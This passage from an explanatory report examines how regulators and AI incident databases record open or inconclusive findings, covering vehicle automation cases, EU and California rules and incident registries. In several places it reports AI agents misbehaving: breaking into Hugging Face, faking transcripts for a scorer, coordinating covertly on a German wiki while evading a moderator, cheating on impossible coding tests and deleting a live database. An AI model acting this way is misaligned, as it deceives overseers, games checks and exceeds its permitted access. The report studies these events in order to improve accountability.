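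A year later Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six such events in Phoenix in April 2026 and another on 18 May in which seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. It was therefore a mistake to treat the 2025 closure as a clearance on construction zones, although NHTSA did not necessarily miss this fault at the time. The recall covers only cars capable of driverless freeway travel, and the earlier incidents may have had other causes.

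Some people took the closure as a clearance. Benzinga announced in its headline that Waymo had been "cleared", and argued in the article that the closure showed that Waymo's use of laser sensors was effective. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a client note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, says that NHTSA closed the case "finding no systemic safety violations". It also gives the figures from when the case opened, 22 incidents and no injuries, although NHTSA had since counted 367 incidents and an injury. Waymo's own statement was more accurate. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was pleased NHTSA had "concluded their investigation and closed our case", and made no claim about the agency's findings.

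### Tesla's Smart Summon

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets people use a phone to move their car around a car park. NHTSA investigated the feature in about 2.6 million vehicles from 6 January 2025 to 3 April 2026. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. In most of the impacts, the car hit a parking gate, a neighbouring car or a short bollard when the user could not see all round the car in the app.

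During the investigation, Tesla released six software updates. Four improved the detection of blocked cameras and two improved the response to gates and other objects. NHTSA does not report that Tesla gave users a better view, so the most common problem may remain. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but it added that closing "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist" and reserved the right to act again.

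NHTSA confirmed that crashes happened but made no finding on whether Summon had a safety defect. It makes this clear in a disclaimer at the end of a two-page document, but in the "Action" line above the summary it states only that Tesla's updates accompanied the closure.

The reason for closing the case holds up well even if the incident count is far too low. Tesla supplied 142 of the 159 incidents from its own data, and NHTSA does not estimate how many others occurred. But owners had used Summon millions of times. Even with only two million uses, Tesla and NHTSA would have had to miss more than 99% of incidents for the true rate to reach 1% of uses. Drivers might well not report a scraped bollard, but they would be much more likely to report an injury.

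iTnews' *US ends probe into Tesla remote driving feature* correctly gives low frequency and severity as NHTSA's reasons. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Smart Summon Investigation* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, calls the outcome "a clean bill of health", which is exactly what NHTSA had said it was not giving.

### What "closed" can mean

In another Tesla case, NHTSA used "closed" for an investigation that it was expanding. The investigation examined whether Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, warns drivers when glare or dust obscures its cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives 18 March 2026 as the "Date Closed" because NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis that day. CBT News reports that the new stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

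NHTSA had identified only nine crashes in that case, far fewer than in the Summon case, but one was fatal. Tesla had also described limits in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA was right to continue, because the harm was serious and there may have been more of it than NHTSA had found.

NHTSA closed its largest Tesla case in April 2024 after finding a serious problem. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Tesla's weak checks on driver attention left a "critical safety gap" and identifies at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. NHTSA closed the case because Tesla had recalled all cars with the system, but on the same day it opened a recall query to assess whether Tesla's remedy was adequate.

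The Autopilot document also gives only a combined total for crashes excluded for different reasons. Of 956 crashes, NHTSA set aside 489 because it had too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. If all 489 were unrelated, the remaining 467 would be 49% of the crashes NHTSA could assess. If NHTSA lacked data on all 489, the figure would be 100%. With a separate count for each of the four reasons, readers could have worked out the actual percentage.

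A case can also close because the product has been withdrawn or the legal question has changed. NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after Cruise filed a recall and stopped operating. Newsday reports that NHTSA had reviewed 2,759 reports of collisions, five of which involved a Cruise car hitting a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Certification* (2025) closes a query into how Zoox certified its purpose-built vehicles because the agency had exempted them from the relevant standards.

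| Case | Reason for closing | Where the defect question stood |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Two recalls and a review of the data | Recalls for poles and barriers; no reported finding on traffic controls or construction zones |
| Tesla Smart Summon | Incidents rare and minor | No finding either way |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, poor visibility | Upgrade to a deeper investigation | Serious concerns, still under investigation |
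| Tesla Autopilot | Recall | Inadequate controls confirmed; the remedy untested |
| Cruise | Recall, and no cars left on the road | A defect the company had acknowledged |

### How much proof each stage requires

Lawmakers generally require less proof for a report than for a recall or an award of damages, because a needless report costs much less.

| Stage | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
| NHTSA opens an investigation | Reports that suggest a possible defect |
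| A US court enforces a recall order that the manufacturer contests | A safety defect, which the government must prove |
| A company reports a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | A causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| An EU court awards damages for a defective product | A defect, damage and a causal link, although the court can sometimes presume the defect or the link |

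Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

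Under Article 73, a provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This helps keep a fair re-test possible. Article 73 does not specify what the complete report should contain if the cause remains unknown. "No causal link established" would be a poor choice because it would be equally true of a system that investigators had cleared.

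The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, before most of the high-risk rules took effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should start to apply to providers on the same dates.

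Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty took effect in August 2025. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. Companies that signed the code also promise updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved.

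### A claim with missing evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Under Article 10 the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can presume some of this in four situations:

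- **Withheld evidence.** If the manufacturer fails to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect.
- **A safety breach or an obvious malfunction.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- **Typical damage.** Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
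- **Excessive difficulty.** If the claimant faces excessive difficulty despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court presumes whichever of them is too hard to prove.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a retired teacher pays for a new AI agent in 2027 to sort her family photographs, and 14,000 of them disappear in one evening. A specialist recovers most for €3,000. She blames the agent, while its provider suggests that she deleted the folder herself or that her disk failed. The Directive covers her loss because the photographs were private, but it would not cover a professional photographer's loss of clients' pictures.

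The teacher has the specialist's invoice and a message in which the agent reported "tidying" the folder in the minute it disappeared. This makes her claim plausible, so the court orders the provider to disclose the transcript and identify the model version. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect. It does not automatically presume that the defect caused the loss, but she may be able to rely on the rule about typical damage. Lawyers may well dispute whether a presumed defect counts as an established one for that rule.

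Suppose the provider discloses everything it has, but the transcript breaks off before the deletion. Experts run the same version of the agent 200 times on copies of the folder, and it deletes photographs it should have left alone in six runs, or 3%. A buyer is entitled to expect better, so a defect seems likely. To decide causation, the court has to compare the agent with the other explanations, even though the agent behaves properly 97% of the time. If a slip of the hand or a disk failure would wipe the folder in that minute on only one in 1,000 such evenings, the agent is about 30 times as likely to be the cause. Even if the agent's true rate is 1.4%, the bottom of the 95% interval, it is 14 times as likely.

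If the court also accepts that proving what happened inside the model would be excessively difficult, she should win unless the provider can rebut the presumption. A log from her computer showing that another program deleted the folder would probably rebut it. If the agent had deleted nothing in 200 re-tests, its true deletion rate could still be as high as 1.5%, but she would have little evidence of a defect. She would then probably lose, even if the court accepted that proof was excessively difficult.

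This is a sensible way for a court to divide losses when it has to end the dispute. A judgment for the teacher would establish that the provider owes her €3,000. If the court presumed the defect or the causal link, anyone who later cites the judgment as evidence about the agent should say so.

### Below California's threshold

California officials said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the same attack.

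Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Act defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
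- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The Act limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported a physical injury from the attack, so it best fits the fourth kind. Some agents had faked parts of their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. An official would have to decide whether this was an attempt to subvert the developer's monitoring, and whether the crude fakes made a catastrophe materially more likely. The official could reasonably decide that they did not make one materially more likely.

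Hugging Face would still have been harmed under that answer, because agents broke into its systems. The officials could accept every fact about the break-in and still find that it fell outside the four categories. OpenAI and the officials could both have been right, because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable under the EU's code even if nobody gets hurt. The EU notification therefore doesn't prove that the harm was worse than the officials thought.

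The record of a threshold decision should also include its date and the facts it relied on. Wijk and colleagues found the faked transcripts only in mid-August, so an official who decided in July would probably not have known about them. A useful entry would be "break-in confirmed; not reportable in California on the facts known on this date". If the entry omitted the confirmed break-in, readers might well assume nothing serious had happened.

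### When an open finding should end

A company can fairly object that an open finding burdens it indefinitely. Customers, insurers and city officials may treat suspicion as proof, and the company can't prove that a fault will never appear. Tesla can't tell from NHTSA's promise to act again "if warranted by future circumstances" which circumstances would count. Many people would call it unjust for a prosecutor to keep a suspect under that sort of threat for years.

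The objection is strong when the record is vague, but much weaker when the regulator names the evidence it lacks and what would close or reopen the case. The company usually holds that evidence, so it can often end the uncertainty by providing it.

Such a record could include the software versions that the investigation covered, as NHTSA's new inquiry into Waymo and school buses shows. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but some Waymo cars had driven past buses in that state. In a recall filing published by NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which caused some cars to classify themselves as blocking another vehicle and needing to move on. NHTSA had closed its general investigation less than four weeks before that release. Even if it had cleared the cars in July, that finding would not have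 covered the August software.

Waymo said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026), NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo's stated completion date. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, also describes the query as a test of whether the recall worked.

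The incidents show that the fix did not eliminate the fault, but it may still have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the fix had prevented 80% of incidents and the number of cars had stayed the same, slightly more than half of the incidents would still have come after it. To judge how much the fix helped, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

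In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman (2026), a specialist in automated vehicle safety, questions the credibility of Waymo's process for validating rapid software fixes and asks why the company did not treat them as recalls from the start. His criticism is a good reason for a regulator to ask for test results before it accepts a repair as grounds for closing a case.

An open entry on the school buses could look like this. The conditions are invented, and a regulator would have to choose its own.

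| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do cars with the November 2025 fix still pass stopped school buses illegally? |
| Finding | Yes, in some cases; whether the fix reduced the rate is inconclusive |
| Missing evidence | The number of stopped buses met before and after the fix, and the number passed illegally |
| Clear if | A further repair is followed by 3,000 varied encounters without an illegal pass, under a check that would probably have caught one |
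| Close without clearing if | Waymo retires the software, or the records needed no longer exist |
| Reopen if | A car passes a bus illegally, or a new release changes how cars predict other traffic |

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean encounters would put the upper limit on the rate at about 0.1%. The encounters would have to cover many roads and bus stops, and the regulator should set how many are needed before it sees the results.

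If evidence has disappeared through no fault of the company, the fairest treatment is to close the case without clearing the product. The company is no longer under investigation, but the finding remains "insufficient evidence". If the company destroyed the records or refuses to produce them, it has a much weaker claim to having the case closed, and the regulator can reasonably keep it open.

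## Incident databases and reports with missing information

Editors of public incident databases work mostly from news articles, court filings and companies' own statements. They cannot demand records from a company, as a regulator can before closing a case. They often have to list an event before anyone has established what happened, and readers who count the entries may not realise this.

### Admitting a case on an allegation

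The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit catalogue, held more than 1,200 incidents by 2025. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to record publicly documented allegations without trying to adjudicate every claim. At least one source must clearly support the date, system, mechanism and harm. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They add "reportedly" or "allegedly" to titles where the evidence calls for it.

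This is a sensible threshold, because a database that required proof would be nearly empty. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies that provide or deploy AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents. Mandatory reporting would help, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) points out that some facts would still be missing, since a company may have logged too little or someone may have destroyed the logs.

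Two of the AIID's conventions make it hard to distinguish the kinds of record that the first section separates. Its "AI issue" category covers alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", which includes both harm that has not happened and harm that nobody has found. Editors also leave out routine "Unknown" tags, so unless the optional notes explain an empty developer field, it could mean either that nobody knows who built the system or that no editor has looked.

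Researchers who use the data sometimes omit the word "alleged". *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the AIID as "dedicated to tracking realized harm", though it mentions near misses in the next sentence. Allmendinger and colleagues write that public databases have recorded more than 9,000 incidents in which AI directly or indirectly caused harm. They checked for harm in the news reports behind 6,129 of these, but for the other 2,872 they relied on the editors of the AIID and a similar catalogue, who also accept allegations, near misses or controversies. The 9,000 is a count of reported incidents, and nobody has confirmed harm in all of them.

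### How CSET codes doubt

CSET's researchers went through part of the AIID and coded each incident for harm. They used two versions of their codes.

| Question | Codes | Treatment of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version: was harm caused, or nearly? | "Harm caused", "Near miss", "Unclear/unknown" | A separate code |
| Earlier version: did anyone die? | "True", "False", "Unclear" | "False" if there is no evidence of a death |
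| Later version: is the technology clearly linked to the harm? | "Yes", "No", "Maybe" | "Maybe" if the link is unclear |
| Later version: how far did tangible harm get? | Levels for a harm event, a near miss and an issue, or "unclear" | Annotators who choose "unclear" or leave a blank must explain why |

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives totals for 100 incidents under the earlier version. Annotators recorded harm in 41, a near miss in 15 and "unclear" in 44. The share that caused harm is therefore 41% if the unclear cases count as harmless, 73% if they are excluded and 85% if they all count as harmful. For deaths, the totals are 8 "true" and 92 "false". "False" means only that annotators found no evidence of a death, though many readers will take it to mean that nobody died. That reading is probably right in most cases, since the press tends to report deaths.

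Annotators following the instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* may record discrimination only on clear evidence. They must mark conflicting accounts as unsure and must not assume discrimination just because they would expect it. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* illustrates the levels of tangible harm with a self-driving car that runs a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue. CSET does not separate events from issues for intangible harms such as discrimination, partly because reports seldom contain enough detail. A total for discrimination may therefore include cases where it only might have occurred.

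The published totals omit the annotators' explanations. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give one count for all coded incidents and another for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. In education, for example, the counts are 15 and 6. The other nine may have involved no harm or no AI, or the annotators may have been unable to tell, and the charts do not show how many fall into each group. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. By 2025, roughly three quarters of the incidents in the database had no CSET code. Those incidents belong under "not examined".

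Other projects have coded the same incidents. Annotators who use a taxonomy of goals, methods and failures label each technical cause "known" or "potential" and quote the text they relied on, so a later editor can change "potential" to "known" when better evidence is available. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade each incident from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" in 13 categories of harm. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so readers cannot tell whether injuries were trivial or the report never mentioned any.

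### Harm that happened and harm that someone demonstrated

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by using separate fields for whether a real party suffered harm, how the event became public, and what role the AI played, for instance whether an agent acted or a person acted on its output. The registry holds 487 records of AI agent events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

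Two events from 2025 show why the first field matters. A coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database, and this is recorded in the registry as realised harm. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues classify this vulnerability as a demonstrated capability because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

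The main results cover the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) of which involve realised harm. The share for the whole registry is 38%, partly because the registry includes 44 records of driverless cars and other non-generative machines, and all but one of those involve harm. The share also depends heavily on how the events became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
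|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| A flaw that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share of records with realised harm in the whole registry would fall from 38% to 31%, even if no agent had become safer. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 main records, none with realised harm. Excluding those 75 records raises the share among the main records from 24% to 31%.

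The separate fields also cast doubt on an apparent link between autonomy and harm. Among the main records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but 76 of the 83 records on assistants are disclosed flaws or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of disclosure types, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups are too small for this adjustment to be reliable. Autonomy may still increase harm, but the registry can't show whether it does, because nobody knows how many agents of each kind ran without trouble.

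Kumar and colleagues calculate how much doubt about the AI's role could change their results. They flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. In their coding, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involve realised harm. Reclassifying the debatable records to make this figure as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%. They leave safeguards out of their statistics because the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not report whether any safeguard worked.

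The harm field is less precise. The Copilot flaw counts as "demonstrated" because nobody documented harm, but criminals could also have quietly used a flaw without anyone documenting the harm. A third value, such as "harm not investigated", would separate these cases. The second reviewer could also see the first one's labels, which limited the check. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what counts as an incident.

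### Reports that leave out what an analyst needs

An analyst may also want to know why an agent went beyond its limits. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations to see whether they contained enough information to answer that. In Bouke's model, each attempt at a task ends with the agent finishing within its limits, stopping safely or escaping its limits, or else the agent tries again. The chance of an escape on one attempt is

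*e* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and *b* is the chance that its environment lets it succeed.

Incident reports usually describe only the attempt that succeeded. If the barrier had blocked ten earlier attempts, the agent was persistent and the barrier worked fairly well, but if it had blocked none, it may have been useless. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the barrier held in about half of the runs where the model tried. The incident reports do not give the counts needed for this calculation.

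The escape rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. An agent with a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing on each attempt will escape in about 9% of runs limited to ten attempts, but in about 43% of runs limited to 100. A published escape rate is therefore hard to apply elsewhere unless the limit is published with it.

Bouke grades the evidence behind each answer.

- **High:** Bouke read the primary report, such as the developer's own account.
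- **Medium:** Bouke could read only part of it, or read it through another source that quoted it.
- **Low:** Bouke had only press coverage, a blog post or, for six evaluations, an abstract.

Of the 22 incidents, 18 have a High grade and four have a Medium grade. The grades measure how close Bouke got to the source, so a company's own account can earn a High grade even if nobody has checked it. Much of this evidence is therefore best treated as claims that may not have been checked.

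A fixed rule then gives each quantity one of three verdicts: identifiable, identifiable after someone relabels the data, or not identifiable. To estimate the chance of an escape on each attempt, an evaluation must define an attempt and release step-by-step records or counts. If it does not distinguish running out of attempts from failing the task, every verdict drops by one level. A script applies the rule, so Bouke cannot adjust a verdict by hand to suit a conclusion.

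| Missing information | Reports without it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits | 9 of 22 incident reports |
| Whether the agent stopped or carried on | 5 of 22 incident reports |
| Whether the agent had any means of stopping | 21 of 22 incident reports |
| Whether a run failed or used up its attempts | 79 of 102 evaluations |
| Whether the agent knew its limit | 90 of 102 evaluations |

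Only 26 evaluations released step-by-step records, even in part, and none contained everything the model requires.

Bouke improved the handling of missing information during the audit. A second reader, who had not seen the first answers, agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of the incidents. In nearly all the disagreements, one reader had inferred an answer and the other had written "unknown". The readers also disagreed about whether agents had stopped, so Bouke tightened that question. Readers now enter "no" only if the report states that the agent carried on, and "unknown" if it doesn't mention this. Bouke did not extend the rule to every question. In the table of 79 evaluations, those that don't mention separating failure from exhaustion are marked "no", though some may have done so without reporting it.

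To test how much the partial and undetermined answers matter, Bouke counted with and without them. The number of evaluations that treat safe stopping as an outcome in its own right is 26 without them and 38 with them, which is fewer than half in both cases.

The audit also separates what published figures prove from what they only suggest. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Bouke labels this ratio "identified" because it follows from OpenAI's figures. In another study, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of runs on a set of impossible coding tasks, but in only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. One possible explanation is that the model was stopping more often,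 but Bouke labels this an "interpretation" because the new option may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

### Medical reports with too little information

Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 safety reports on medical devices that use AI. They judged that 108 were possibly related to the AI and that 148 had too little information to tell. The share of reports possibly related to the AI is therefore between about 25%, if none of the 148 are counted, and 60%, if all of them are.

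| Treatment of the 148 | Calculation | Share possibly related to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as unrelated | 108 of 429 | 25% |
| Left out | 108 of 281 | 38% |
| Counted as related | 256 of 429 | 60% |

The middle figure is right only if the 148 resemble the other reports, and they may not. A nurse who sees a wrong reading often cannot tell whether software produced it, and if it did, the report would be both vague and related to AI. Even the 25% is not a firm minimum for harm caused by AI, since those 108 reports were only "possibly" related. The counts are also two years old and should not serve as a rate for devices now in use.

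Drug-safety reviewers have a finer set of labels for such reports. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) use six categories for how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. Three are "certain", "probable" and "possible", and the other three distinguish evidence against a link from a lack of evidence.

| WHO-UMC category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and another drug or a disease offers a plausible explanation |
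| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or reviewers are still examining some |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

If reviewers sorted the 148 device reports this way, they would know which ones to pursue. A report would be "conditional" if the manufacturer still had the device's logs and "unassessable" if the logs were gone. "Unlikely" would require a positive reason to doubt the link. The scheme also lets reviewers consider whether a reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. Doctors can seldom justify that test when the reaction was serious, but a hospital can usually re-test an AI system on a copy of the case without endangering anyone.

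A missing log may itself be a fault that needs fixing. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose that hospitals review AI failures much as surgeons review deaths and complications, without assigning blame. If reviewers lack logs, do not know the model version or cannot reproduce the output, they record this as a limitation and, where relevant, as a governance vulnerability that requires corrective action. The reviewers still use the clinical record to complete the review, which ends with a named owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan.

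This handles an inconclusive finding well because the hospital has to address the gap even if it can never explain the original case. For example, it could refuse to renew a contract unless the vendor keeps and shares logs. The qualification "where relevant" also matters because a hospital should not have to overhaul its record-keeping when a single log would have been only slightly useful.

Mui and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works on incomplete cases. Two of the researchers applied it to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. But all five cases included full prompts and outputs, so the reviewers never had to decide what to do when these were missing.

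### A German wiki and its suspected developer

In early September 2026, two researchers reported that AI agents had been using a German website as a message board. The site, DseWiki, was a largely dormant wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. According to Reuters, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents online.

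tbreak (2026) gives dates from the researchers' published report. The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June they began addressing one another, pooling answers and sharing ways around restrictions. Willison adds that a moderator cleaned up some of the pages on 2 June, and that the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed the moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts in total and Reuters more than 15,000 edits, so an entry should give both figures and say who counted what.

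The posts are strong evidence that agents used the wiki but much weaker evidence of who built the agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's". Fortune (2026) referred without qualification to "OpenAI's agents" on 7 September, but two days later Fortune (2026) called them "seemingly built by OpenAI". Willison writes that the activity stopped on 22 June "presumably because OpenAI shut them down", clearly marking the explanation as a guess.

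An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The spokesperson seemed to assume OpenAI's involvement but did not state it. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, citing Reuters' sources, reports that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks.

The attribution may have become firmer since. Bouke's audit includes a May incident, graded High, in which agents used a public wiki as a message board. The audit includes only incidents with a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an evaluator or a government body. This suggests that an official account existed by late September, although Bouke's entry does not name the developer.

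Entries in incident databases can be badly wrong, as in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor groups news reports and publishes AI-generated summaries of them, and it has at least three entries on the wiki.

| OECD entry | Date of the event | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) | Spring 2024 | Agents "linked to OpenAI" |
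| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) | From May 2023 | OpenAI, without qualification |
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) | None in the summary | OpenAI, without qualification; also covers the attack on Hugging Face |

A count of these entries would give three incidents, two of them in the wrong year. The third entry also combines the wiki with an attack that OpenAI's spokesperson called unrelated. Duplicates are common in this work, and Kumar and colleagues removed 115 duplicates from their 602 candidate records.

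The AIID's format has a field for the "alleged developer", so an editor could enter OpenAI there without asserting that it built the agents. But the database uses that label for every developer, including those that have admitted their part. Readers can't tell a strong attribution from a weak one unless the editor explains the basis for the attribution. An entry written in early September could have looked like this.

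| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | AI Agents Reportedly Built by OpenAI Used German Programming Wiki as Message Board |
| Event | Established: agents made thousands of edits between 24 May and 2 July 2026 |
| Alleged developer | OpenAI |
| Basis | The researchers' report and Reuters' unnamed sources |
| Company's position | Told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face; attribution neither expressly confirmed nor denied in that statement |
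| Would settle it | An explicit statement from OpenAI, or a match between the edits and its transcripts |
| Last checked | The date on which an editor last looked for a newer statement |

If OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, the editor would change the basis and the date and leave the description of the event alone. Researchers have since found more websites with similar traces. Each website needs its own line on attribution, because another developer's agents could have left some of the traces.
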